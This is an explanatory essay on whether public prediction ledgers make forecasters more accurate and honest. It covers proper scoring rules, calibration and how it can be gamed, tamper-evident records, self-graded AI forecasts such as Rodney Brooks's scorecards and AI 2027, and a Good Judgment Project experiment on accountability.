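# Whether public prediction ledgers make forecasters more accurate and more honest

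## What a prediction ledger is and how it could change forecasts

A prediction ledger is a dated record of forecasts that others can see. The forecasts are fixed before anyone knows the outcomes and later scored against what happened. Weather forecasters have long kept such records. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, noted that the grading of weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, and proposed a score that forecasting tournaments still use. The practice has since spread beyond weather. A research agency of the US intelligence services sponsored a tournament on world politics starting in 2011, several public websites let anyone forecast elections and wars, and a few bloggers grade their own predictions every year.

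People who promote ledgers usually hope that forecasters who know they will be scored will become more accurate and say what they really believe. Scoring guarantees neither. A ledger might show which forecasters were already good without improving any of them. That would still be useful, but it is a different benefit and requires different evidence.

### The parts of a ledger

A ledger needs a question, a dated probability, an outcome, a score and an audience. Written resolution criteria specify how the question will be answered and by when. Good Judgment Open, a public site where anyone can forecast, is a working example. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* includes a sample question on whether North Korea will conduct a missile test before 1 January 2025. Under the site's rules, the deadline is 11:59:59 pm Pacific time on 31 December 2024, and staff settle the answer from credible press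 reports unless the question names another source. A forecaster enters a percentage, which stands until she changes it. The site computes a score for each day the forecast stood, shows the average on her profile page, and ranks her against other users.

The number and the written rule matter because they make it possible to score a forecast. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, depending on context. Nobody can learn from a forecast that vague, because it can't be scored.

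### The Brier score, and why candour pays

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Somebody who said 70% scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and 1 is the score for complete certainty about the wrong answer. (Brier's original version adds the squared gaps for both "yes" and "no", which doubles everything. Good Judgment Open uses that 0-to-2 scale, so the same successful 70% forecast scores 0.18 there.)

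If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance and says so, she expects a score of 0.09 seven times in ten and 0.49 three times in ten, which averages 0.21. If she says 90% to sound more decisive, she expects 0.01 seven times in ten and 0.81 the rest of the time, which averages 0.25, a worse score.

| What she says | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | What she expects, believing 70% |
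|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

A forecaster does best by saying what she thinks, and she loses as much by being 20 points too cautious as by being 20 points too bold. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) gives the general formula. If the probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is due to luck, which no forecaster can remove, and the second is the penalty for saying something other than p.

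Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster can't expect a better score by stating something other than her belief, and strictly proper if stating anything else makes her expected score worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the general idea back to at least 1952. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) describes how researchers developed it in the 1970s into a principled way of assessing forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology.

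Many sensible-looking rules fail the test. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, another public forecasting site, describes a rule under which your score is the probability you gave to whatever happened, with higher scores better. Our forecaster with the 70% belief would expect 0.58 from saying 70% and 0.70 from saying 100%, so that rule rewards feigned certainty. Metaculus itself uses a logarithmic score, which is proper and penalizes misplaced confidence much more heavily. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 points if she is right and loses 2.3 if she is wrong.

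Because the penalty in Aldous's formula is a square, shading a forecast by 5 points worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0025, and shading it by 10 points worsens it by 0.01. A forecaster with an outside reason to sound bolder or safer than she feels, such as an employer or a following, can therefore do so with almost no effect on her expected score. A platform's own rules can also undo a proper score's incentive to be honest, as Sempere and Lawsen (2021) argue about several sites in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*.

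### Calibration and skill

A forecaster is calibrated when the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Checking this means sorting many forecasts by stated probability and counting how often the events in each group happened. Brier published an early table of this kind for 85 forecasts of rain. It rained half the time when the forecasters had put the chance at 80% or more, and 7% of the time when they had put it below 20%. They could evidently tell when rain was more likely, but their high probabilities were much too high, and Brier advised adjusting the probability scale.

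Calibration alone is a poor test of expertise. Suppose it rains every second day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while another says 50% every day. Both are well calibrated, but only the first helps people decide whether to take an umbrella. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) compares such a pair. Their calibration scores are the same, but the first forecaster has a Brier score of 0 and the second has 0.25.

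The raw Brier score has a trap of its own, which is that it depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Someone who correctly gives 5% to events with a 5% chance expects a score of about 0.05. Someone who correctly gives 50% to coin-flips expects 0.25, and she knows just as much about her questions as the other does about his. So forecasters who chose different questions cannot be ranked by their raw scores, and analysts turn to the skill score:

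skill score = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score)

The baseline is some simple method such as the long-run frequency of the event. A skill score of 1 is perfect, 0 means no better than the baseline, and a negative number means worse. In Brier's paper, ten real forecasts of rain scored 0.19 on the 0-to-2 scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. The skill score is therefore 1 − 0.19/0.42, or about 0.55. (The choice of scale drops out, because it doubles both numbers.)

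Skill scores only partly solve the problem. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier version the benefit of gaming them shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows. Skill scores are also unstable on small samples, particularly for rare events, according to the verification guide kept by the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international group of meteorologists. The cleanest comparison is still between people who answered the same questions over the same period.

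### Two meanings of "improvement"

Writers on forecasting often conflate the claim that a ledger changes how a person forecasts with the claim that it shows readers whom to trust. Tetlock and colleagues, whose Good Judgment Project won the intelligence agency's tournament, make both claims in a single article. They use their tournament data to support the claim that tournaments reveal who gives the more accurate probabilities, but they only suspect that people in polarised debates who enter a tournament "will learn to make more circumspect claims."

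A ledger can improve published forecasts by making forecasters more accurate or by helping editors select the accurate ones, and both can produce the same average score. Suppose ten forecasters answer the same questions. Five average a Brier score of 0.15 and five average 0.25 (lower is better), so the group averages 0.20. After a year, an editor checks the ledger and drops the weaker five. The forecasts she publishes now average 0.15, a quarter better than before, although no individual forecaster has improved. This is a selection effect. Her readers would have seen the same gain if she had kept all ten and each had improved by a quarter. Telling the two effects apart requires following individual forecasters over time and comparing them with similar forecasters who have no ledger.

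*Track records for those who have made lots of predictions*, a Cold Takes blog post that collects graded forecasts, relies wholly on the claim that people with good past calibration have given others a reason to believe them in future. That is reasonable, but it takes many questions to tell a better forecaster from a worse one. In simulated tournaments of 100 questions, Aldous found that a forecaster whose probabilities were typically 10 percentage points off beat one who was 15 points off only about three times in four.

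If a ledger does change people, it could change what they say they think or how they actually think, a distinction Tetlock and Mellers draw for analysts in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*. An analyst who lowers a forecast from 95% to 80% on hearing that it will go on record may have reconsidered the evidence, or she may have stopped exaggerating her confidence. If 80% is nearer the truth, her score improves whether she has better judgement or is being more honest.

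### What honesty means here

Honesty in forecasting has three parts, and a person can manage one while failing at another.

The most obvious form of honesty is reporting the probability one believes. According to the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, the meteorologist Allan Murphy called this "consistency" and distinguished it from quality, the match between forecast and event. A sincere forecast can still be badly wrong. Forecasters can also score well without reporting their own beliefs, and Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast at the start of many tournament questions because people could otherwise get decent scores by copying it. This form of honesty is the hardest to test because nobody can observe belief directly.

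A public ledger could also make it harder for forecasters to hide their misses. Cold Takes links to evidence from 2015 that a well-known ESPN sports analyst had edited old rankings to look better in hindsight. It also discusses the cartoonist Scott Adams, who won attention for confidently predicting Donald Trump's victory in 2016. Adams later gave Joe Biden a 0% chance of winning the Democratic nomination, which earned the worst possible Brier score, but readers tend to remember the hit. To keep forecasters from hiding misses, Good Judgment Open doesn't let them withdraw or delete forecasts. They can skip questions without penalty, though, so they can still avoid the ones they expect to get wrong.

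The last part is wording claims so that they can fail. Saying that something "might" happen is the mildest way to avoid this. Tetlock and colleagues list two defences that forecasters use when their predictions are in trouble, that the event almost happened and that it will happen eventually. Resolution criteria with a date rule out both defences if somebody writes them before the outcome and applies them strictly. Tetlock and Mellers can easily imagine managers who inflate their unit's accuracy by adding easy questions or by reclassifying errors as "almost right".

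Each part of the ledger therefore addresses a different kind of dishonesty. A proper scoring rule discourages forecasters from reporting probabilities they don't believe, a permanent record makes it harder to hide misses, and resolution criteria make it harder to exploit vague wording. A ledger with an excellent scoring rule but an editable archive would do little to prevent forecasters from hiding their misses.

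### How a ledger might work, and what would show it

The simplest way a ledger could change forecasts is through feedback, which doesn't require anyone but the forecaster to see the scores. For example, a forecaster might see that events she gave a 90% chance happen only 70% of the time, and lower her estimates. If feedback works this way, people who receive their scores should gradually become more accurate than similar people who don't, as more questions resolve.

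Accountability could affect forecasts before the first score arrives, since people who expect to be judged may take more care. It matters what they are judged on. Outcome accountability means answering for whether forecasts proved accurate, and process accountability means answering for how one reached them, whatever the outcome. In some of the studies that Tetlock and Mellers review, accountability improved the calibration of probability estimates, but in others it made people more defensive and more committed to failing courses of action.

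Selection can improve forecasts even if no forecaster changes. Evidence for it would show that past scores predict scores on new questions, and that dropping or down-weighting weak forecasters improves the combined forecast while each forecaster's own accuracy stays about the same.

Reputation and money both give forecasters something to win or lose besides the score. An experimenter could isolate the effect of either by keeping the questions and the scoring rule fixed and varying only the public ranking or the payment. Either incentive could quite possibly make forecasts worse, because forecasters can easily adjust a forecast away from what they believe.

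Unlike the other mechanisms, audience pressure depends on third parties. Readers, clients or voters would have to notice a bad record and go elsewhere, and forecasters would have to care. Researchers can test for this by checking whether pundits with poor scores lose followers and whether those pundits then forecast differently. If audiences ignore the scores, a public ledger adds only the influence of peers and rivals to what a private one already does.

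### Who sees the score

How many of these routes can work depends on who can connect a score to a person. In a private ledger, only the forecaster and the scorekeeper can. If forecasters use pseudonyms, other users see a record and perhaps a rank, but an employer or a newspaper reader does not know whose it is. If the ledger is public and uses real names, anyone can connect a score to a person.

Most experiments test only the first two. Philip Tetlock made his name with a study, published in 2005, in which 284 experts made about 29,000 predictions. He and his colleagues recall that he had to promise anonymity to get wary professionals to cooperate, so the study had no public winners or losers. On the Social Science Prediction Platform (2025), users forecast the results of research studies and choose whether to show their names on the leaderboard. In August 2025 the user with the most forecasts,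 647 predictions across 80 studies, was listed as "Anonymous".

Feedback can work well in such settings, and so can selection, since a scorekeeper can give more weight to a good forecaster without knowing who she is. A forecaster with a long-standing pseudonym also has a reputation to protect, at least among fellow users. But a columnist's or a bank chief economist's salary and public position depend on what she says, so results from volunteers with usernames may not apply to her. The experts' insistence on anonymity also suggests that many of the people with the most to lose from a named ledger would decline to join one. If so, its scores would mainly cover people who were already comfortable with scrutiny.

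## How predictions are recorded and graded, and where the record goes wrong

Before a forecast can be graded, someone has to word it, record it, keep it unchanged and decide whether it came true. Any of these steps can go wrong, even when the record keeper means well. Rodney Brooks (2018), a roboticist who once ran MIT's AI laboratory, keeps one of the more careful records. On New Year's Day 2018, he published three tables of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and he has reviewed them every year since.

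### From the wording to the grade

Brooks promised to be very precise, but called precision about what he was predicting "almost impossible". In a recent Twitter exchange, he had remarked that people last went to the Moon without AI or machine learning. Someone replied that they had used machine learning, because the spacecraft's trackers relied on a statistical method called Kalman filtering. He therefore expected people to claim that things he had placed years in the future had already happened. One of his predictions, that venture capitalists will not realise before 2021 that a start-up needs more than deep learning to pay off, has no clear answer. In a comment reprinted in his *Predictions Scorecard* (2019), he conceded that nobody would know exactly when investors' views changed.

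The forecaster also chooses which forecasts to record. Brooks (2026) recalls in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that Bitcoin cost about $13,000 when he was writing his tables, and that he thought the price was insane. He almost predicted when it would fall to $200, but left the forecast out because he knew nothing about cryptocurrency. That was a sensible reason, but readers know about the omission only because he told them eight years later.

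Leaving out misses after the fact does more damage. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 events a 70% chance each, and only 50 happen. She is badly overconfident, and her Brier score is 0.29 on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). If she drops 29 of her 50 misses, 50 of the remaining 71 events happened, or 70%. She now looks almost perfectly calibrated, and her Brier score improves to 0.21. She could get about the same result without deleting anything by also giving a 70% chance to 67 events that are almost certain to happen.

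Entries can also change by accident. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that he had not altered the text of his predictions since 2018. His original post dates the first driverless taxi service in a major American city "NET 2022", meaning no earlier than 2022, and his *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* gives the same date. The January 2026 table has "NET 2021". This is probably a copying error, and it affects no grade because Brooks holds that no truly driverless service existed even in 2023. But the new date makes the prediction slightly easier to meet, and readers can find the change only by comparing old posts.

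Finally, someone has to decide whether the event happened. Words like "driverless" can change their meaning in eight years, and a forecaster who grades herself benefits from choosing the meaning that makes her prediction right. Self-grading still has some value, because the forecaster usually knows what she meant, and readers can dispute her grades if she publishes a reason for each one.

### Timestamps, append-only logs and hashes

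Some of these problems have technical remedies. A timestamp can show that a text existed by a certain date, but it is weak evidence if the forecaster can change it. A blogger can edit both a post and its date, so it is better if an outsider keeps a copy. Brooks relied on this in 2018, when he noted that copies of his post would survive elsewhere. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), published by a small website, puts a link to an archived copy beside each news story it quotes.

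In an append-only log, people can add entries but can't change or remove old ones, so a correction has to appear as a new entry after the mistake. A hash, which is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a text, can help enforce this. SHA-256, a common method, turns a text of any length into 64 characters, and changing a single comma gives a completely different result. If each entry includes the hash of the one before it, rewriting an old entry changes every later hash, and anyone who has saved a recent hash can detect the change.

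Hashes also let a forecaster commit to a forecast without revealing it, which is useful if the forecast might move a market or give away a company's plans. She publishes the hash today and the text after the event, and readers check that the two match. She should add random characters to the text before hashing it, because otherwise a reader could discover the forecast by hashing likely ones, such as "yes, 70%", until one matched.

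None of this stops a forecaster from choosing which predictions to reveal. She could publish 1,024 hashes, one for each possible set of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, and later reveal only the correct set. To rule this out, she has to number her entries in a single series and promise to reveal them all, and readers have to count any unopened entry as a miss. Even then, she could keep a second series under another name. A hash also doesn't show that a forecast is clear, that she believed the number she gave, or that she will grade it fairly.

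### Why calibration alone can be gamed

Even when the record is complete and unaltered, a forecaster can pass the best-known test of probability forecasts, calibration, without knowing anything useful. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013) point out in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* that someone who gives the long-run frequency of rain as their forecast every day will pass the calibration test that the statistician A. P. Dawid proposed in 1982.

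A forecaster who says 50% every day is well calibrated if it rains every second day, but she has to know how often it rains. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that even a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can achieve almost perfect calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does, if she chooses her forecasts partly at random.

A simplified version of the method shows how a forecaster can become well calibrated without learning anything about rain. Suppose she may say only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and she tallies what happened after each. So far it has rained too often on the days she said 30% and too seldom on the days she said 40%. Today she picks one of those two numbers with a weighted coin. Rain will help her record if she says 40% and hurt it if she says 30%, and dry weather will do the reverse. With the right weights, the expected help and harm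 almost cancel in either case. If her record at some number is already exactly right, she uses that number. Otherwise she can always find a pair of neighbouring numbers like this, because it can't rain too seldom on days when she said 0% or too often on days when she said 100%. As long as the weather doesn't depend on how her coin lands, her errors stay small relative to the number of days.

According to Marinovic and colleagues, later work showed that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that runs for a limited time. Researchers have found tests that such a forecaster can't pass, but only by adding assumptions, for example about how nature can behave. The practical answer is to publish a Brier score or skill score alongside the calibration chart.

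All of these measures need probabilities, and some of the best-known self-graded records about AI don't have any.

### Rodney Brooks and "no earlier than"

Brooks dates his predictions. "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028, "BY 2028" means by then, and "NIML" means not in his lifetime, which he assumes will last until 2050. Under the rules in the 2019 scorecard, he colours a NET entry green, for entirely accurate, if the date arrives without the event, and red if the event comes early.

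A "no earlier than" (NET) prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date, which favours sceptics. Brooks said in 2018 that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. In 2025 they were below 8.5%. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, counts the entry as correct but also calls it "probably wildly optimistic". He says much the same about his predictions for people on Mars, which he expects to mark "not wrong" in 2032 and 2036. Anyone who wrote "NET 2028" beside every proposed invention would score well, because so many arrive late or never. Brooks had recognised part of this problem by 2019, when he wrote rules that let him change a green NET entry to pale blue if the event still hasn't happened years later.

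In that August 2026 post he graded seven predictions before their dates had arrived. He marked six correct, all of them "no earlier than" (NET) claims. The seventh was that space tourists would be making suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026, which he conceded was too optimistic. In one entry he had predicted that a major city would ban human-driven cars from a sizeable area no earlier than 2027 and by 2031. He has claimed the NET half as correct and thinks the 2031 half is in "grave danger".

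Grading early probably did little harm here. One of the six claims was that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028, and Waymo, Google's robotaxi company, was in five cities in 2025 and aiming for ten in 2026. But forecasters who mark their own claims correct before the deadline are still predicting the outcome, and they improve their own records by doing so.

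The taxi entries also show how criteria change. Brooks had meant cars that drive without any human help, and Waymo's cars sometimes get advice from remote staff. His 2019 scorecard already ruled out services with a remote human driver, so he didn't invent this objection to escape a miss. In August 2026 he relaxed the rule for the 50-city entry to count Waymo-style services. This made his prediction easier to refute, but it still held.

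But he had also predicted that no driverless taxi service in any major American city would let passengers choose where to get in and out before 2032. By January 2025 he thought that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", although it was still more restrictive than a human driver about where it stopped. Under the relaxed rule he would probably have to mark that entry wrong. Instead, Brooks has a category called "hemming and hawing" for events that look like what he said would take much longer but depend on people behind the scenes. He still wants credit for those predictions. He may be right on the substance, because a taxi that needs remote staff costs more to run, but he alone decides which definition applies to each entry.

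Brooks also retired the long tables in the August post, with 19 predictions still open. He will discuss each one when it falls due, and the old posts are still online, but readers will no longer get the whole record on one page every January.

Brooks has still done far better than the executives whose promises annoyed him. In 2017 he collected 20 of their predictions about self-driving cars. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and none had come true. But someone who said no to all 18 would have done as well as Brooks. To show more skill than that, a sceptic also has to predict when things will happen. Brooks has had some success at this. He predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he credits large language models with fulfilling that in 2023, although he says the date was lucky and he had no idea what the big thing would be. Probabilities would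 make this skill easier to test, because a forecast of "20% by 2028 and 60% by 2035" can lose points for being too slow as well as too fast.

### The State of AI Report

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions each year for the following twelve months and grades them in the next edition. Most of them say that something will happen, so the report doesn't have the advantage of a sceptic, who can score well by predicting that things won't happen. Of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48% if only full hits count and 57% if a partial earns half a point.

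The team has been strict about deadlines. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. It marked the prediction a miss in 2019 and did not change the grade, even though chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022.

The standard for a partial is looser. The team gives one to a forecast that was wrong as written but had the right event at the wrong size, the right trend but the wrong company, or a number that came close to the threshold. It gave 8 partials among the 59 forecasts made up to 2024 and 5 among the 10 made in 2025, when it had only 2 full hits. Counting each partial as half a hit raises the 2025 result from 20% to 45%. The team advises readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion" and publishes a reason for every verdict.

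The team reasonably argues that its 48% hit rate shouldn't be compared with a coin flip, because it mostly predicts unlikely events such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. If well-informed outsiders would have given these events a 20% chance on average, being right 48% of the time is impressive. But if the team was privately 80% sure of each prediction, it was badly overconfident, and its Brier score, with partials counted as misses, would be about 0.35. If it was 50% sure, the score would be 0.25. The published record is consistent with either level of confidence, and the team could settle the question for future forecasts by printing a probability next to each.

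The breakdown by topic is even less informative, because the team had made only four forecasts each on geopolitics and investment. Up to the 2024 forecasts, it scored 38% on both of those topics and 75% on industry.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed story of how AI might develop up to superintelligence at the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and their co-authors included many numbers that they could check later. Because the story as a whole can't simply be marked true or false, they graded it by comparing the pace of real events with the pace it predicted.

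*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated a "pace of progress" for each quantitative prediction in the AI 2027 scenario. A pace of 50% means that real progress was half as fast as in the scenario. The results varied widely. The scenario has the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, a rise about a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

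Lifland and Kokotajlo then had to combine 15 such results, 7 of which were about computing power. A simple average gave 75%, and the median was 84%. They thought these methods gave computing power too much weight, so they grouped the predictions into categories and combined those, which gave 58–66% and a headline figure of about 65%. In a made-up example with seven computing predictions at 100% and two other categories of four predictions, all at 50%, the simple average would be 73%, but the average of the three categories would be 67%.

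| When and how they averaged | Pace compared with *AI 2027* |
|---|---|
| February 2026, by category | 58–66% |
| February 2026, mean of individual predictions | 75% |
| February 2026, median of individual predictions | 84% |
| August 2026, several methods | 70–90% |

Their choice made their own scenario look worse, which is to their credit. But a scorekeeper who wanted a higher grade could easily have defended using the simple average.

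It was also somewhat unclear what they had predicted. One measure was the length of coding task, in human working time, that AI systems can complete 80% of the time. Progress on this measure was at 104% of the pace in a central run of their 2025 model, but only 66% of the pace in the graph they had shown readers, because the graph contained an error. They reported both figures.

Another measure was uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research. After publishing, the authors decided that they had overestimated uplift at the start of the story. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore about the same as their original estimate for the start, and the grade was very low even though they thought uplift had grown a good deal. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project (2026) suggested that the grade was arguably too harsh. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one side had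 to explain that a 17% figure for uplift mostly reflected this revision to the starting level.

By August the estimate had risen from 65% to about 75%, within a range of 70–90%. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had by then dropped the old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power, and split uplift into two measures. The two estimates are therefore not directly comparable, and part of the rise may come from the change in what they counted. Lifland and Kokotajlo handled the revision itself well by adding a labelled update to the February post and leaving the old figure in place.

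An outsider had reached a more favorable verdict in autumn 2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* puts progress "roughly one month behind the scenario" and calls the scenario's mid-2025 predictions substantially vindicated. But August 2025 was only about four months after the scenario was published. If four months of predicted progress took five, the pace was 80% of the predicted one, which is not far from the authors' own figures.

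### What the authors forecast next

The forecasters revised their forecasts several times while they were grading. One milestone they track is when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April. In August his median was November 2027, and Lifland and colleagues gave January 2030 for Lifland and January 2029 for their co-author Brendan Halstead.

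The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately and substantially slowed development. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. Even Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

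Grading their own predictions seems to have changed the forecasters' views only slightly. Kokotajlo said the August grade moved his forecast by one month. The forecasters named a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, as the biggest single cause of the November change. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters took this to mean that AI's contribution was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, they had put overall progress at about 75% of the story's pace.

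Grading their predictions may have influenced the forecasters more than they realise. The February grade implied that the final run-up to superintelligence would start around mid-2028, which was earlier than Kokotajlo expected, and by April his median for full coding automation was mid-2028. But new AI systems and new measurements of them also appeared in those months, and no similar group of forecasters saw the same evidence without grading themselves. The forecasters also use the grade as evidence about how fast AI is moving and adjust their dates to fit. This can make a forecaster more accurate without making them more careful or honest.

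### An outsider grades "Situational Awareness"

In his June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called it "strikingly plausible" that AI would match human researchers by 2027. Two years later, an outside reader who runs a scorecard website graded eight of the essay's main predictions. Three were on track, one was wrong, two were open and two were too early to grade.

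The wrong prediction was Aschenbrenner's claim that open-source models would fade and that secret algorithms would give the US a lasting advantage. The grader put the best Chinese open models only three to six months behind the leaders in mid-2026. A commenter objected that this was not a clear miss, because open models were still well behind and investors plainly believed in the closed ones. Much of the disagreement was about what Aschenbrenner had meant. If he meant only that the very best models would stay closed, he was right. The grader instead judged the claim as a careful reader would have understood it in 2024, and admitted that this choice largely decided the verdict.

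The grader also published what would change each verdict. The verdict of "wrong" would change back to "open" if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two generations of models in a row. Such a rule makes it harder for a grader to change the criteria later, and self-graders could easily adopt it.

An outside grader has less reason to be lenient than the forecaster, but may have other interests. This one disclosed having a website to promote and using Anthropic's Claude to help gather the evidence. Outsiders also choose which claims to grade, and because concrete claims are the easiest, a scorecard may skip the broad strategic claims that mattered most to the argument. Nor can an outsider make a vague prediction precise after the fact. Aschenbrenner could have prevented most of the dispute by saying in 2024 how far behind open models would fall, and on which tests.

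## Whether being scored makes forecasters more accurate

Laboratory experiments gave psychologists good reason to expect that scoring people on results would worsen their judgment. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviewed this work and found that it mostly favoured process accountability, which means holding people accountable for how they reach a judgment. People who expected to explain their reasoning searched for information more thoroughly than people who would answer only for the result, and they were less likely to keep putting money into a failing investment.

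In 1996, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates published the experiment most relevant to forecasting. Participants made judgments about other people's attitudes. Those who had to justify how they reached their judgments gave better-calibrated probabilities than those held accountable for accuracy, although they also considered more irrelevant information. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, which adds pressure without telling him how to do it.

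There are several reasons to doubt that this finding holds for forecasting in general. If it did, a ledger would be a bad idea, because it scores only results.

### Why the laboratory may mislead

Most of these experiments lasted a single session. A score can make people nervous immediately, but they can only learn from it if they go on to make more forecasts. A short experiment therefore captures the main drawback of outcome accountability but misses most of the possible benefit.

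The tasks were also unusually stable. The experimenters knew the right answers, and often knew a good method for reaching them. In a 1986 experiment that Patil and colleagues describe, people held accountable for their accuracy were less likely to use a simple rule they had been given, and tried to find something better. Looking for a better rule is a mistake if the given one is the best available, but it makes more sense when nobody has a reliable rule, as with most questions about elections and wars.

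*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three experiments in which people combined several clues into one judgment. Process accountability gave better results than outcome accountability when the task was fairly simple and each clue counted separately. It had no such advantage when the meaning of one clue depended on another, as is often the case in political forecasting. Mass protests, for example, may threaten a government only if the army is also divided.

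Experimenters also tended to treat the two groups differently. According to Patil and colleagues, experimenters usually told the outcome group what standard to meet, but left the process group to guess what the evaluators considered a good method. People who don't know what an evaluator wants tend to think in a more balanced way, so they can defend themselves against any objection. But most workplaces spell out the approved method, so employees can follow it without thinking hard. Many experimenters also promised the process group an interview about their reasoning, which may have made its members feel valued, while some outcome groups got only a bonus.

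The effect of accountability also depends on the audience. Lerner and Tetlock (2003), in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, argue that accountability can reduce bias, have no effect or make things worse. In an advertising agency, for example, the research department's bosses tend to like numbers, while the creative department's bosses prefer empathy and personal judgment. *Do the Right Thing*, which reports an experiment simulating an agency meeting, warns that managers who have to justify themselves may lean further towards their own department's style. A ledger with a proper scoring rule rewards accuracy rather than a style of thinking, as long as forecasters care more about their scores than about what their colleagues like to hear.

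### A ten-month experiment

The Good Judgment Project, the team that won the US intelligence agency's tournament, ran a much longer test in the tournament's fourth season. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 volunteers forecast up to 137 questions, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory by the end of the year. They could revise their forecasts at any time. The group was unusual in that 94% had a university degree and 39% had taken part the year before. The researchers gave every volunteer 90 minutes of online training and randomly assigned each one to one of three kinds of accountability.

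The researchers told the outcome group to be as accurate as possible, using any method they liked. These forecasters got a Brier score each time a question closed, about three times a month, and could see how they ranked.

The process group instead received a monthly score out of 100 for their methods. Half of the score was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier seasons, such as revising forecasts often and clicking through to relevant news stories. The other half was based on how trained forecasters elsewhere in the tournament rated their written reasons. People in the process group learned how each question turned out, but they didn't see their accuracy scores until the season ended. A hybrid group received both kinds of score, weighted equally.

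The researchers compared the groups by averaging each group's forecasts every day and scoring the average. The scores below use the 0-to-2 Brier scale, where lower is better and a forecaster who says 50% on every yes-or-no question gets 0.50. Two of the groups used a separate website, which the researchers had set up to compare scored forecasters with unscored ones.

| Group | Website | Training | Brier score of the averaged forecast |
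|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Main | 90 minutes | 0.28 |
| Hybrid | Main | 90 minutes | 0.30 |
| Process | Main | 90 minutes | 0.33 |
| Outcome, untrained | Main | None | 0.27 |
| Outcome | Separate | 15 minutes | 0.28 |
| No accountability | Separate | None | 0.41 |

The comparison between the three trained groups on the main site is the most reliable because the researchers randomly assigned people to the groups. The outcome group's averaged forecasts scored about 16% better than the process group's, the opposite of what the laboratory work suggested.

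The advantage was much less clear for individual forecasters. On the Brier score, the difference between the outcome and process groups was only just statistically significant. It disappeared when the researchers used the plain distance between forecast and outcome instead of the square of it. Individuals in the hybrid group did about as well as those in the outcome group. A group's average forecast can improve more than its members' own forecasts, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. So the scores in the table probably overstate how much outcome accountability helped the typical person.

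The change over time is better evidence that individuals learned. People in the outcome and process groups were about equally accurate on questions from early in the season, but the outcome group was ahead on later ones. If scoring worked mainly by making people try harder or making them nervous, the gap should have appeared at the start rather than growing over ten months. Both groups found out the answers, so that alone can't explain the gap. The outcome group also had a running score, a rank and a reason to care about accuracy, and the researchers could not tell which of these mattered most.

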